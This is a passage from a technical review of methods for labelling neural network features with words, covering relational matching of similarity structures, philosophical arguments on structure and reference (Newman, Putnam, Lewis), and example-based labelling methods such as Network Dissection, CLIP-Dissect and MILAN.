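Mini-vec2vec used 60,000 sentences and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. For GTE and GTR, Dar raised the number of clusters from 20 to 30 because the method often produced a poorer map with only 20 clusters. With 30, it still occasionally produced a poorer map from GTR to GTE, with an accuracy of about 90%.

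Rotating a space leaves all its distances unchanged, so the success of a near-rotation means these embedding models must arrange English text in much the same way. The scale of the matching also mattered. Jha and colleagues had tried Gromov–Wasserstein matching on thousands of individual texts. It found almost none of the correct partners between models with different base networks, even though both sides contained the same texts. Dar's approach succeeded by matching a few stable groups first and individual texts later.

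*Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu, 2026) removes the explicit matching step. The method places both sets of activations on a sphere and rotates one set until its dense regions lie over those of the other. It starts with a loose measure of overlap, then tightens it, aligning whole groups first and then individual points.

The researchers tested the method by joining the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another with the same design. On handwritten digits, the combined network classified 96.6% of images correctly, compared with 96.8% when they calculated the rotation from 1,024 known pairs. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 72.8% and 73.5%. Each result came from the best of 50 random starts, chosen by the method's overlap score. When the measure of overlap was tight, runs with high scores generally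 had high accuracy, so a user could pick a good run without pairs. For CLIP and for word vectors, however, the method often still needed anchors.

### Evidence from word translation

Translation between languages is a closer precedent for naming features, because the items to match are words. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known method. Dar recounts that it was one of several early methods to use adversarial training, which, like vec2vec, relies on a discriminator. Houry and colleagues' results for Spanish and German show how well relations alone can work for related languages.

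This success depends on favourable conditions. Dar notes that many of the methods use properties specific to vocabularies, such as word frequencies and words that two languages share. Most words also have a counterpart in the other language, whereas a model's features often have no single matching word. Artetxe and colleagues pointed out that some methods fail when the two bodies of text cover different subjects.

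Narayanaswamy and colleagues give examples of how such a translation goes wrong. They supplied 100 English–French word pairs as anchors, then looked up other words. For "forest", the correct "forêt" came first, but for "horse", the correct "cheval" came second, after "chien" (dog). For "bird", the correct "oiseau" came seventh, after the words for fish, chicken, cat, tree, dog and animal. These are a few chosen examples, but they fit Roads and Love's finding that confusing similar concepts harms a matching the least.

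### Translating features

An embedding describes a whole text, but naming features requires matching individual components. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested whether indirect requirements like those in vec2vec could align SAE features across models. Using three vision models, they separately measured whether the SAEs could translate one model's activations into another's and whether features with the same number stood for the same thing in both models.

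Cycle consistency scored 0.07 for translation and zero for matching features, on scales where the best systems scored between 0.7 and 0.8. Translating activations into the other model and back often recovered them fairly well even when the alignment was poor. This can happen because a translator that turns every cat into a dog on the way out and every dog into a cat on the way back returns its inputs intact. Requiring the two models' overall distributions of feature activity to match also scored zero for matching features.

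When 1% of the data consisted of known pairs, meaning the same images run through both models, the scores rose to 0.73 for translation and 0.80 for matching features. Dhimoila and colleagues conclude that purely unsupervised objectives do not recover a meaningful item-by-item alignment on real data.

This conclusion does not necessarily contradict the success of vec2vec, because Dhimoila and colleagues did not require translations to preserve the similarities between pairs of items, which was essential to vec2vec. Their experiments therefore count against using cycle consistency and distribution matching to align features, but leave open whether preserving pairwise similarities would have worked. They also show that a system can translate whole activations well while matching features poorly. With paired training data, a system trained only to translate scored 0.73 for translation and 0.22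 for matching features. A successful vec2vec map between two models would therefore not show that their features correspond.

### Correcting similarity scores for chance

The broader claim that models converge depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways larger models can appear more alike without being so.

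Vector length can inflate some measures of similarity between models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items in two models. When the vectors are long relative to the number of items, even random, unrelated vectors score well above zero. This chance level rises roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the vector length and n the number of items, so wider models get higher scores. The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on vector length. It is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 items.

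The number of layers has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 40 layers give 960 comparisons, and the highest of 960 chance scores will usually be larger than the highest of 100.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and recalculated the score each time, including the choice of the best layers. The shuffled scores give a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

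(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and any result below zero counts as zero. An original score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 combinations of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The mutual nearest-neighbour score's correlation with ability remained about 0.85 after calibration. Further tests indicated that the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them. The researchers therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

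*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that, with the original study's preprocessing, calibrated CKA still rises with language model size, at least in direction, and concludes that the question of global convergence remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and the neighbour score differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so a difference between their results cannot be attributed to local and global structure alone.

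The dispute matters for relational matching because its usual objective sums squared differences between similarities. If models and vocabularies share neighbours but not distances, that objective penalises differences unrelated to meaning. Rank-based scores, such as the one Roads and Love used, would be safer.

### How fine the agreement is

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the shared neighbourhoods are very local. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some may be only loosely related to it because the set contains nothing closer. Two models can then agree because they have few alternatives to choose from. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with another about the same make.

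Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for neighbours in larger collections. The best vision and language layers shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 candidates, but only 0.8% among 15 million. Chance cannot explain this fall, since the chance level is tiny in a large collection. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models did not show the same collapse, and still shared between 35% and 62%. When the list of neighbours always covered the closest 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories and that the earlier evidence for shared neighbourhoods reflects those categories.

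They also checked whether short captions caused the mismatch. They generated descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs and calculated the correlation between the two models' pairwise similarities. Longer descriptions raised the correlation, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words, where it was only 51% to 58% of the correlation between two vision models.

One of their results complicates the division between shared broad structure and unshared detail. When they compared only pictures of the same class, the correlation was 77% to 85% of the level between vision models, a higher percentage than for all pictures together. The evidence for a mismatch in detail therefore comes more from the neighbour counts and from another test, in which agreement was highest when the researchers kept only the three main directions of variation in each model.

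The trend towards closer agreement may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the original upward trend when ability was measured with reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The trend partly continued for two older measures, which are closer to predicting text.

Broad agreement between models and people would still be useful for naming features. It could be enough to distinguish a feature for vehicles from one for musical instruments, but not to decide between "saloon" and "hatchback". Large dictionaries contain many features that differ by this little.

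### From models to people

Even perfect agreement between two models would not show that either one organises concepts as people do. The embedding models in vec2vec all learned from human text, and the translation tests used mostly English passages, so the models' similarity could come from the text. Two models might agree in placing "hot" and "cold" close together because the words occur in similar sentences, while a person asked how alike the two words are might call them opposites.

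How much this matters depends on where the word relations come from. If a researcher gets them by counting how often words appear together in text, relational matching only requires the relations among the model's features to resemble those among the words. A model trained to predict text has a good chance of having such features. But a label is useful only if readers understand it correctly. If the model's "hot" feature has different relations from the readers' concept of hot, "hot" can be the best available label and still lead them to expect the wrong behaviour.

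A direct test would be to ask people how similar pairs of concepts are, then compare their judgements with a model's similarities for the same pairs. It would also need a measure of how well people agree with one another, since no model should be expected to match an individual better than another person does. The comparison of people and language models on 93 colours follows this approach, but colours are a small and unusually orderly part of human vocabulary.

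Dhimoila and colleagues showed participants the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model, then asked which of two other sets of images came from the matching feature in a second model. When the features were well aligned according to the researchers' score, the odds of choosing correctly were 2.75 times those for unaligned features. People can therefore recognise what well-matched features have in common, but the experiment did not test how they would organise the concepts on their own.

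Training material also seems to affect how a model arranges concepts. Narayanaswamy and colleagues aligned DINOv2, which learned from images alone, with the image half of CLIP, which learned from images and text. They looked for pictures in CLIP's space with few close counterparts in DINOv2's. The poorest matches included banners, pennants, scoreboards and tags, which often carry writing. People learn from sight, touch and conversation together, so we have little reason to expect their concepts to fully match those of a model trained only on text.

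### Children's early concepts

Research on how children learn words offers some support for relational matching. *Signatures of cross-modal alignment in children's early concepts* (Aho, Roads and Love, 2023) reports that people can relate patterns in what they see to patterns in language, even when the two do not occur together, and use this to make inferences about new concepts. Cars and trucks, for example, appear in similar scenes and in similar sentences.

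*Systems alignment in concept learning* (Aho, Love and Roads, 2023) describes the concepts that children learn first as near-optimal sets for inferring new ones by alignment. The researchers attribute this to dense connections, meaning that the sets contain many closely related concepts, and suggest that relations between close concepts are especially stable across vision and language. They also built artificial sets with the same structure and found that these were better for learning new concepts. This supports the idea that children could learn by alignment, although their early concepts could suit alignment even if children do not use it.

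A trial of relational matching on a language model could borrow this design and start with a dense group of familiar words, such as animals, foods and household objects, instead of a random sample from the dictionary. But the words that help most to locate a group of features may also be the hardest to tell apart within that group.

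## When structure leaves more than one translation

Even when a model and its readers organise concepts in exactly the same way, the relations they share may fit several translations equally well.

### Symmetry

A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves every relation unchanged. Let σ be a rule that replaces each word with a word from the same vocabulary, never using a replacement twice. It is a symmetry of the word similarities W if

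W(σ(u), σ(v)) = W(u, v)

for every pair of words u and v. Leaving all the words in place always meets this condition, so the symmetries that matter are those that move at least one word. If there is one, relational matching has no unique answer, since applying the symmetry to the best assignment gives a different assignment with the same total.

A small change to the bread and butter example creates a symmetry. Suppose "bread" and "butter" both have a similarity of 0.55 to "knife" and 0.05 to "road", and the other numbers stay the same.

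| Features | Similarity | Words as assigned | Squared difference | Words with bread and butter swapped | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f3–f4 | 0.78 | bread–butter, 0.80 | 0.0004 | butter–bread, 0.80 | 0.0004 |
| f1–f4 | 0.61 | knife–butter, 0.55 | 0.0036 | knife–bread, 0.55 | 0.0036 |
| f1–f3 | 0.52 | knife–bread, 0.55 | 0.0009 | knife–butter, 0.55 | 0.0009 |
| f1–f2 | 0.19 | knife–road, 0.20 | 0.0001 | knife–road, 0.20 | 0.0001 |
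| f2–f3 | 0.08 | road–bread, 0.05 | 0.0009 | road–butter, 0.05 | 0.0009 |
| f2–f4 | 0.02 | road–butter, 0.05 | 0.0009 | road–bread, 0.05 | 0.0009 |
| Sum | | | 0.0068 | | 0.0068 |

The two assignments tie for the lowest sum, and the next best has a sum of 0.1248. Feature f4 is closer to f1 than f3 is, but this asymmetry doesn't help name the features because the words have no corresponding asymmetry.

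The method still finds that f3 and f4 are "bread" and "butter" in some order, so "bread or butter" would be an accurate label for either. A single anchor, such as knowing that f4 is "butter", determines both labels. Another word, such as "toaster", would also help if it were closer to "bread" than to "butter" and the method could tell which feature it belonged to. Without such help, a vocabulary with ten interchangeable pairs has 1,024 equally good assignments.

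### Near-symmetry

Exact ties are rare in measured data. A more common problem is near-symmetry, where two assignments differ in cost by less than the error in the measurements. In the original example, swapping "bread" and "butter" raised the sum from 0.0018 to 0.0318. This gap of 0.0300 equals

2 Σ [F(f4, k) − F(f3, k)] × [W(butter, w) − W(bread, w)]

where the sum runs over each remaining feature k and its word w. "Knife" contributes 0.09 × 0.10 and "road" contributes −0.06 × −0.10, which makes 0.015 before doubling. A third word therefore helps to separate two others only if it is closer to one of them in both systems.

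Suppose each measured similarity between features has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The gap then has a standard deviation of 0.02 and falls below zero about 7% of the time, so the method chooses the swapped labels. If the errors are twice as large, this happens about 23% of the time. In the symmetric version, the method has a 50% chance of choosing the swapped labels, however accurate the measurements are.

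Larger vocabularies make such swaps less likely. Even with the larger error, the chance of a swap falls well below one in a thousand once the vocabulary includes a hundred more correctly labelled words, each 0.05 closer to one of the two words than to the other in both systems. This is one reason additional concepts helped in Roads and Love's tests.

More text reduces random error, but it cannot correct a real difference between the model and the vocabulary. If the model relates knives more closely to bread than to butter, and the vocabulary does the reverse, better measurements only make the wrong labels more stable. Repeating the matching on random halves of the text would reveal labels that change because of noise, but not labels that are wrong every time.

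### Newman's objection to Russell

Some philosophers have argued that structure determines far less than this, even without symmetry. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing about its intrinsic qualities. Newman compared such knowledge to what a blind man could be told about a picture.

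He defines structure with an example in which a dot represents each person in a group, and a line joins two dots whenever the two people know each other. The people and the dots have the same structure because they can be paired one-to-one so that two people know each other exactly when a line joins their dots. This holds even though knowing someone is quite unlike being joined by a line.

His argument has three premises:

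1. On Russell's view, we know that some relation gives the external world a particular structure, and we know nothing else about that relation.
2. On Russell's own definition, any set of pairs counts as a relation, however arbitrary the pairs are.
3. Given the right number of things, we can always choose pairs that produce the required structure.

It follows that the claim about structure is trivial. It conveys only how many things the world contains.

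A defender of Russell could insist on "real" relations and exclude "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. Newman replies that real relations are too easy to find. He imagines four events named a, α, β and γ, and a structure in which the first is related to each of the others. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" has this structure, and although it is trivial, it is not fictitious in this sense. The defender must then require the relation to be important, but Newman sees no way to compare the importance of relations when we know nothing else about them.

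His own remedy is to admit that we know one relation directly. He suggests causal proximity, meaning roughly that two events happen near each other in space and time. A claim that the world has a certain structure with respect to that relation could then be false.

Relational matching meets this requirement because researchers count how often features are active together and have to accept the number they get. If they could choose any relation among the features, they could assign 0.80 to f1 and f2 and call them bread and butter. Newman's objection therefore has little force against a co-occurrence table made by a fixed rule. It has more force if researchers try many rules and keep the one whose labels look sensible. The rule can vary in passage size, for example, which differed between Li and colleagues and Winnicki and colleagues. Anyone testing relational matching should choose the rule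 before looking at the labels.

### Putnam's permutations

In the appendix to *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam (1981) proves that two interpretations of a language can disagree about what its predicates apply to and still make exactly the same sentences true in every possible world. An interpretation here determines which things each predicate applies to in each world. Given one interpretation, a second that disagrees with it in this way exists whenever, under the first, at least one predicate applies to some things but not everything in at least one world.

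The proof uses a permutation, a rule that exchanges things within a world. For example, in the sentence "butter is spread on bread", "butter" could refer to bread and "bread" to butter. "Is spread on" is then reinterpreted so that it holds between two things exactly when the ordinary relation holds between the things exchanged for them. The sentence remains true, and so does every other true sentence reinterpreted in the same way, so nobody could detect the change by checking which sentences are true.

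Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, reconstructs the broader argument that Putnam built on results of this kind. Putnam assumes that the right interpretation of our words is whichever one makes our whole theory of the world true. But almost any world offers countless such interpretations, and he holds that no further constraint can single one out. If someone proposes that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word, Putnam replies that this is just more theory, and that its words, including "cause", can be reinterpreted like the rest. If he is right, nothing determines what our words refer to, and a consistent theory that passes every test can hardly be false. Lewis notes that Newman had anticipated the argument.

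The theorem as Putnam states it is not quite correct. Barr's *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's* reports a counterexample by Ed Keenan, equality between two things. Exchanging the two things leaves this relation unchanged, so no permutation produces a second interpretation of it, and first-order sentences can define it uniquely. Barr shows that the same holds on any finite set for every relation that no permutation changes, and that the theorem is true for infinite sets. Ordinary nouns can still be reinterpreted, even in a finite world. If "bread" applies to some things and not others, exchanging a loaf for something that isn't bread changes what the word applies to.

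Putnam's permutations differ from symmetries because he changes the relations along with the names. With four words, all 23 ways to rearrange the labels pass his test. Relational matching keeps the table of feature similarities fixed, so a rearrangement can pass without any mismatch only if it leaves the word similarities unchanged. The altered bread and butter example has one such rearrangement, which swaps "bread" and "butter", while the original example has none.

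### Lewis on natural candidates

Putnam could object that the rule "match features and words with similar relations" is itself a sentence, open to reinterpretation. Lewis's general answer is that an interpretation must conform to the constraint on reference itself. It is not enough to add a statement of the constraint to our theory and find an interpretation that makes it true. To match features with words, a program compares numbers from the model with numbers from the text, and reinterpreting the word "similar" would not change its output.

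Lewis also favours a constraint, taken from the philosopher G. H. Merrill, that makes more natural collections of things better candidates for reference. These are the minority of collections whose boundaries are set by objective similarities and differences. Merrill treats eligibility for reference as all or nothing, whereas Lewis makes it a matter of degree. He ranks silver things above metal things, and green things lower still. Below them he puts "grue" things, which philosophers usually define as things that are green if examined before some date and blue otherwise. Even grue things are more eligible than the countless collections whose members have nothing in common. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and others are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them.

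On this view, the correct interpretation best balances giving words natural referents with making sentences true. Lewis accepts that some uncertainty remains because two candidates can fit a description about equally well. He calls this moderate indeterminacy and contrasts it with the radical kind, in which rival interpretations have little in common. He also doubts that naturalness alone would decide whether a word means rabbits or stages of rabbits, a version of Quine's "gavagai" problem.

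For neural networks, naturalness could help researchers choose which features to name, by favouring a direction that is active on one recognisable kind of input over one that is active on an arbitrary mixture of several. A related idea is that of "natural latents", variables that different observers would have reason to use in describing the same data. But in the symmetric example, the uncertainty is moderate in Lewis's sense, and naturalness would not separate "bread" from "butter" because both are ordinary kinds of thing.

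### Matching colours without labels

Once researchers have fixed and measured the relations, the translation can still be ambiguous, mainly because of exact or near symmetry in the structure. Newman gives a simple example in a footnote, although he uses it for another purpose. Four people form a ring in which each knows only the two beside them. Eight ways of matching their names to the dots on a map of the ring, counting rotations and reflections, fit the pattern of acquaintance perfectly.

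Colours pose the same problem because hues also form a ring, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. If they were evenly spaced, shifting every name by one step would leave all the distances unchanged, and a method could get every colour wrong while matching the distances equally well. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* is therefore a useful test, although it does not discuss symmetry. The researchers used ratings, on a scale from 0 to 7, of how different 93 colours look from one another. The ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, giving each colour as a hex code (a six-character code for its red, green and blue content), and averaged five rounds of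 answers.

They then matched the tables of ratings using the Gromov–Wasserstein objective, and used the colour labels only to check the answer. They ran the matching 500 times from random starting points with different settings and kept the result with the lowest distance. For comparison, they also matched the ratings of people with typical vision to distances in two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB. The table gives the rank correlation with those people's ratings, calculated with the colours correctly paired, and the share of colours that the unsupervised method matched correctly.

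| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Random matching | | 1.1% |

The result for GPT-4 is strong evidence that human colour judgements are uneven enough to identify most individual colours, and that GPT-4's ratings reproduce much of that unevenness. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that individual colours will match. LAB's correlation was only slightly lower than GPT-4's, but almost none of its colours matched. The ratings of people with red–green colour blindness correlated moderately with those of people with typical vision, but only 7.5% of the colours matched.

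The failures may have different causes. GPT-3.5's errors tended to fall on similar colours, as we would expect if neighbouring colours are nearly interchangeable. LAB's errors fell on dissimilar colours, which a rotation or reflection of the ring would produce, but so could other distortions. Comparing how well the correct matching and the chosen one fit would help separate these explanations. A nearly equal fit would indicate a near-symmetry, and a much worse fit for the correct matching would mean that the two structures differ. If the correct matching fit better, the search had failed to find it.

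This experiment matched ratings that GPT-4 gave when prompted, not its internal features. The prompt mentioned people describing colours, so GPT-4 could have drawn on what people have written about colour. The researchers say it remains unclear whether the model represents colours internally as people do, and they suggest repeating the test with its embeddings. They also note that the participants came from an English-speaking region and that the models probably learned mainly from English text, which may have improved the match.

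### Using plausibility to rule out translations

Relational matching usually compares pairs of items. Whole sentences provide more information for ruling out wrong translations, because most wrong translations of a long text are nonsense. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) use this idea in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* to study when someone could translate sperm whale calls into English without example translations.

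Their theory starts with a set Θ of possible translators, each a one-to-one function f that turns a source text x into English. One of them is the correct translator, defined as the one that a hypothetical speaker of both languages would use. The error of any other translator is the probability that it translates a random source text differently. The learner has m source texts and a prior ρ, which gives the plausibility of any English text as a translation. The learner chooses the translator that minimises

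Σ log (1 / ρ(f(x)))

over the source texts, so that its translations are jointly as plausible as possible. A language model can supply such judgements. Goldwasser and colleagues found that GPT-3 considered a calf nursing from its mother more than 1,000 times as likely as one nursing from its father, although both sentences are grammatical.

The theory requires common ground, meaning some overlap between what is plausible in the source and what is plausible under the prior. The prior need not closely resemble the translated texts. An English prior can cover smartphones, for example, even though whales do not talk about them.

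In their first model of language, each sentence reports a link between two things, such as which animal eats which. The English side has n things with d links each on average, and the source side has r of the same things. The parameter α measures how far the two sides agree on the links, from near 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. With a probability of at least 99%, the error of the chosen translator is at most on the order of

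log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Only the second term depends on m, the number of source texts. Quadrupling m halves this term, and it approaches zero as m grows. The first term remains however large m is, because it reflects ambiguity in the links themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of several triangles of links that the learner could confuse with one another, which is a symmetry in the sense used above. Richer links reduce the first term, while halving the agreement α quadruples it.

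With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, log n is about 10. For the first term to be small, each word would then need links to many more than 40 others if α is 0.5, or many more than 1,000 if α is 0.1. These figures are only a rough guide to scale because the theorem leaves out a constant factor.

The second model makes no assumption about how sentences are built. It removes a random share α of all possible texts as nonsense, from both the correct translations and the prior. A translator that ever produces one of the removed texts must be wrong. If it mistranslates a share ε of source texts, and each mistranslation has a chance α of being nonsense, it survives m texts with a probability of roughly e^(−αεm). To eliminate every translator that bad, m has to be somewhat larger than log |Θ| / (αε), where |Θ| is the number of possible translators. The theorem gives a bound of the same form,

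log |Θ| / (α × min(m, T))

up to a constant, where T is the number of texts in the source language. Supervised learning without noise has a similar bound, log |Θ| / m. Apart from the factor α, learning without examples of correct translation therefore need not take much more data than learning with them, provided that the source language is rich enough.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested both models on randomly generated artificial languages. The first test used only 9 things in the source language and 10 in English, with about 5 links each. Accuracy improved with more agreement and with a larger source language. They stress that neither model is meant to describe real language accurately.

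### What features would need

To apply this theory to a neural network, one could treat the list of features active on a passage as the source text and an assignment of words to features as the translator. The amount of data would probably not be the obstacle. A thousand features have 1,000! one-to-one assignments, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 5,900. With α at 0.1 and a tolerated error of 5%, the formula gives about 1.2 million passages, which would be easy to collect from a model that anyone can run.

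The other conditions are harder to meet. The correct translator has to be among the candidates, but real dictionaries contain many features for one word and some features with no word at all. Goldwasser and colleagues allow features without a word to be translated as phrases such as "something about echolocation", and they sketch an extension to translators that lose information. Their bounds also assume that the learner finds the most plausible translator, which may be impossible in practice with a thousand features. Finally, the links and the nonsense in their models are random, and random links among many things leave few ambiguities. But human vocabularies contain many near-interchangeable words, such as the names of fruits, and exchanging two of them often produces another plausible sentence.

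The prior is the most doubtful part. A language model can estimate how plausible a piece of ordinary English is, but a list of active features is a different kind of text. It might contain a topic, a grammatical role and a prediction of the next word, and nobody has a large collection of correct translations to show which lists are plausible. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest describing the source to a language model in a prompt, which could work for features too, but the labels would then depend on what that language model rates as plausible. If a network had linked hospitals with carburettors because of an accident in its training data, the correct translation would look implausible, and the method would tend to choose a wrong one that made the network look normal.

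## Naming a feature by pointing at examples

Shared examples can distinguish features that can't be told apart by their relations alone. If one of two features means "nurse" and the other "hospital", a passage about an empty hospital may show which is which. Naming a feature by pointing means finding a word that applies to the inputs on which the feature is active but not to the rest. Someone or something has to decide whether a word applies to an input, and each method gets that judgment from a different source.

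### Overlap and pointwise mutual information

The probe set is the inputs on which the researcher records a feature's activity. The researcher uses a threshold to classify the feature as "active" or "inactive" on each input. Let A be the set of inputs on which the feature is active, and C the set of inputs to which a candidate word applies. The best label is the word whose C is most similar to A.

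One score is the Jaccard index, also known as the overlap or intersection over union:

IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

The top line counts the inputs in both sets, and the bottom line counts those in at least one.

Another score is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log p(C | A) − log p(C)

Here p(C | A) is the share of active inputs to which the word applies, and p(C) is the share of the whole probe set to which it applies. The score is high when the word applies much more often to active inputs than to the probe set as a whole.

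Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 1,000 images. Wolves appear in 90 images, including 80 of those 100, and snow appears in 300, including 95 of those 100. The overlap is 80 / (100 + 90 − 80), or 0.73, for "wolf" and 95 / (100 + 300 − 95), or 0.31, for "snow". Removing 200 snow images that contain no wolves and on which the feature is inactive would raise the overlap for "snow" to 95 / (100 + 100 − 95), or 0.90, and leave the overlap for "wolf" at 0.73.

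| Probe set | Word | Images showing it | Those with the feature active | Overlap | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images | wolf | 90 | 80 | 0.73 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 images | snow | 300 | 95 | 0.31 | 1.15 |
| 800 images | wolf | 90 | 80 | 0.73 | 1.96 |
| 800 images | snow | 100 | 95 | 0.90 | 2.03 |

Both scores now favour "snow", although the model has not changed. A probe set of animal photographs could have the same effect without anyone tampering with the images, because it would leave out ski slopes and empty mountains.

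PMI also favours rare words. If a sledge appears in only one of the 1,000 images, and the feature is active on that image, "sledge" gets a PMI of 2.30 and scores higher than "wolf", even though its overlap with the feature is only 0.01. A common remedy is to multiply log p(C) by a weight λ below 1. With λ at 0.2, "wolf" scores 0.26, "snow" 0.19 and "sledge" −3.22. The label can also depend on λ, since "snow" scores higher than "wolf" on the full probe set if λ is below about 0.14.

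### Choosing from a list of words

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, applied the overlap score to regions of images. For a neuron and a concept, they calculated

Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

where M(x) is the neuron's most active region of image x, and L(x) is the region labelled with the concept. The link between examples and words comes mostly from the people who labelled the images, although a program assigned the colour names.

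The active regions cover only 0.5% of the total image area, so a concept that covers 5% can score at most 0.10. This helps explain why the threshold is as low as 0.04. Two regions of equal size reach that score when they share about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the choice of threshold and adds that only a small fraction of neurons pass it, even in the best-performing network.

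Many of the labels still made sense to people. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 highlighted image patches for each neuron and asked whether the label described most of them. In the last of an image network's five layers, raters accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only neurons for which raters had already agreed with a human description.

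Bau and colleagues also checked whether arbitrary directions in the activations would match concepts as well as individual neurons do. They rotated the last layer's activations at random, which preserves all the information but mixes the neurons together. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the method does not find high overlap for every direction.

CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP in place of human labels. CLIP estimates p(t | x), the probability that word t describes image x. One of the scores that Oikarinen and Weng tested is a weighted PMI:

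Σ log p(t | x) − λ log p(t)

The sum runs over the images that most activate the neuron, and p(t) is the word's average fit to such images across all the neurons in the layer. Words that suit every neuron therefore score low. But a single image for which CLIP gives a good word a tiny probability can rule that word out, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number.

Their preferred version softens this by treating membership of the set of active images as uncertain. It gives each image a probability q(x), which falls from 0.998 for the most active image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The term log p(t | x) becomes

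log (1 + q(x) × (p(t | x) − 1))

If CLIP gives a word no chance at all on the hundredth image, the cost is log 0.03, or −3.5, instead of minus infinity.

Using ImageNet's class names as the vocabulary, this version found the exact name for 95% of an ImageNet classifier's output neurons, but only 46% when the probe images came from CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet CLIP-Dissect named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It can do this because CLIP's scores are graded. CLIP may score a picture of a dolphin slightly higher for "heron" than for "sparrow", and such small differences add up over the hundred images that activate the neuron most. A method based on human labels could never choose "heron" without a picture of one. *CoSy* (2024) identifies a drawback of relying on CLIP, which is that CLIP itself is difficult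 to interpret.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, used shared images only once, to translate a whole space of activations. They ran the same ImageNet pictures through a vision model and CLIP, then chose a matrix W and a vector b to minimise the average of

‖Wᵀf(x) + b − g(x)‖²

where f(x) is the vision model's activation for picture x and g(x) is CLIP's. After this step, they could compare any of the vision model's activations with CLIP's vector for any phrase. The images supply the link between the two models, and CLIP supplies the link to words.

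On a test with 17 broad categories of ImageNet pictures, vision models trained without labels chose the right category for 85% of the pictures. On handwritten digits, most models did little better than chance. Moayeri and colleagues also used the map in reverse to turn the class vectors of three image classifiers into single words. People judged the word relevant to pictures of the class in 92% to 95% of cases. Relevance is an easier standard than accuracy, because "animal" is relevant to a picture of a wolf.

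A researcher can also start with a concept and look for features that match it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) calls this a top-down approach and notes that it depends on people's guesses about which concepts to look for, so it leaves many features unexplained.

### Writing a description from the strongest examples

A fixed word list cannot describe a neuron that is active on grass near animals but not on grass alone. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, found such a neuron and developed a method called MILAN to describe neurons in free text. For each neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted, and looks for the description d that maximises

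log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the set of highlighted regions. This is the weighted PMI again, but p(d | E) is now the probability that a person would describe those regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron.

People link features to words by describing examples. For each of about 20,000 neurons, Hernandez and colleagues asked three people to describe the images that activated it most strongly. They trained one model to predict the resulting 60,000 descriptions from the images and another to predict them without the images. They score a description d by taking its log probability under the first model and subtracting λ times log p(d), its log probability under the second. They set λ at 0.2 because subtracting all of log p(d) penalises common words such as "the" and produces broken English.

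On four networks that MILAN had not trained on, its descriptions were closer to human-written ones than Network Dissection's labels were. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on BERTScore, a measure of textual similarity, while Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. MILAN made some mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it sometimes described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region.

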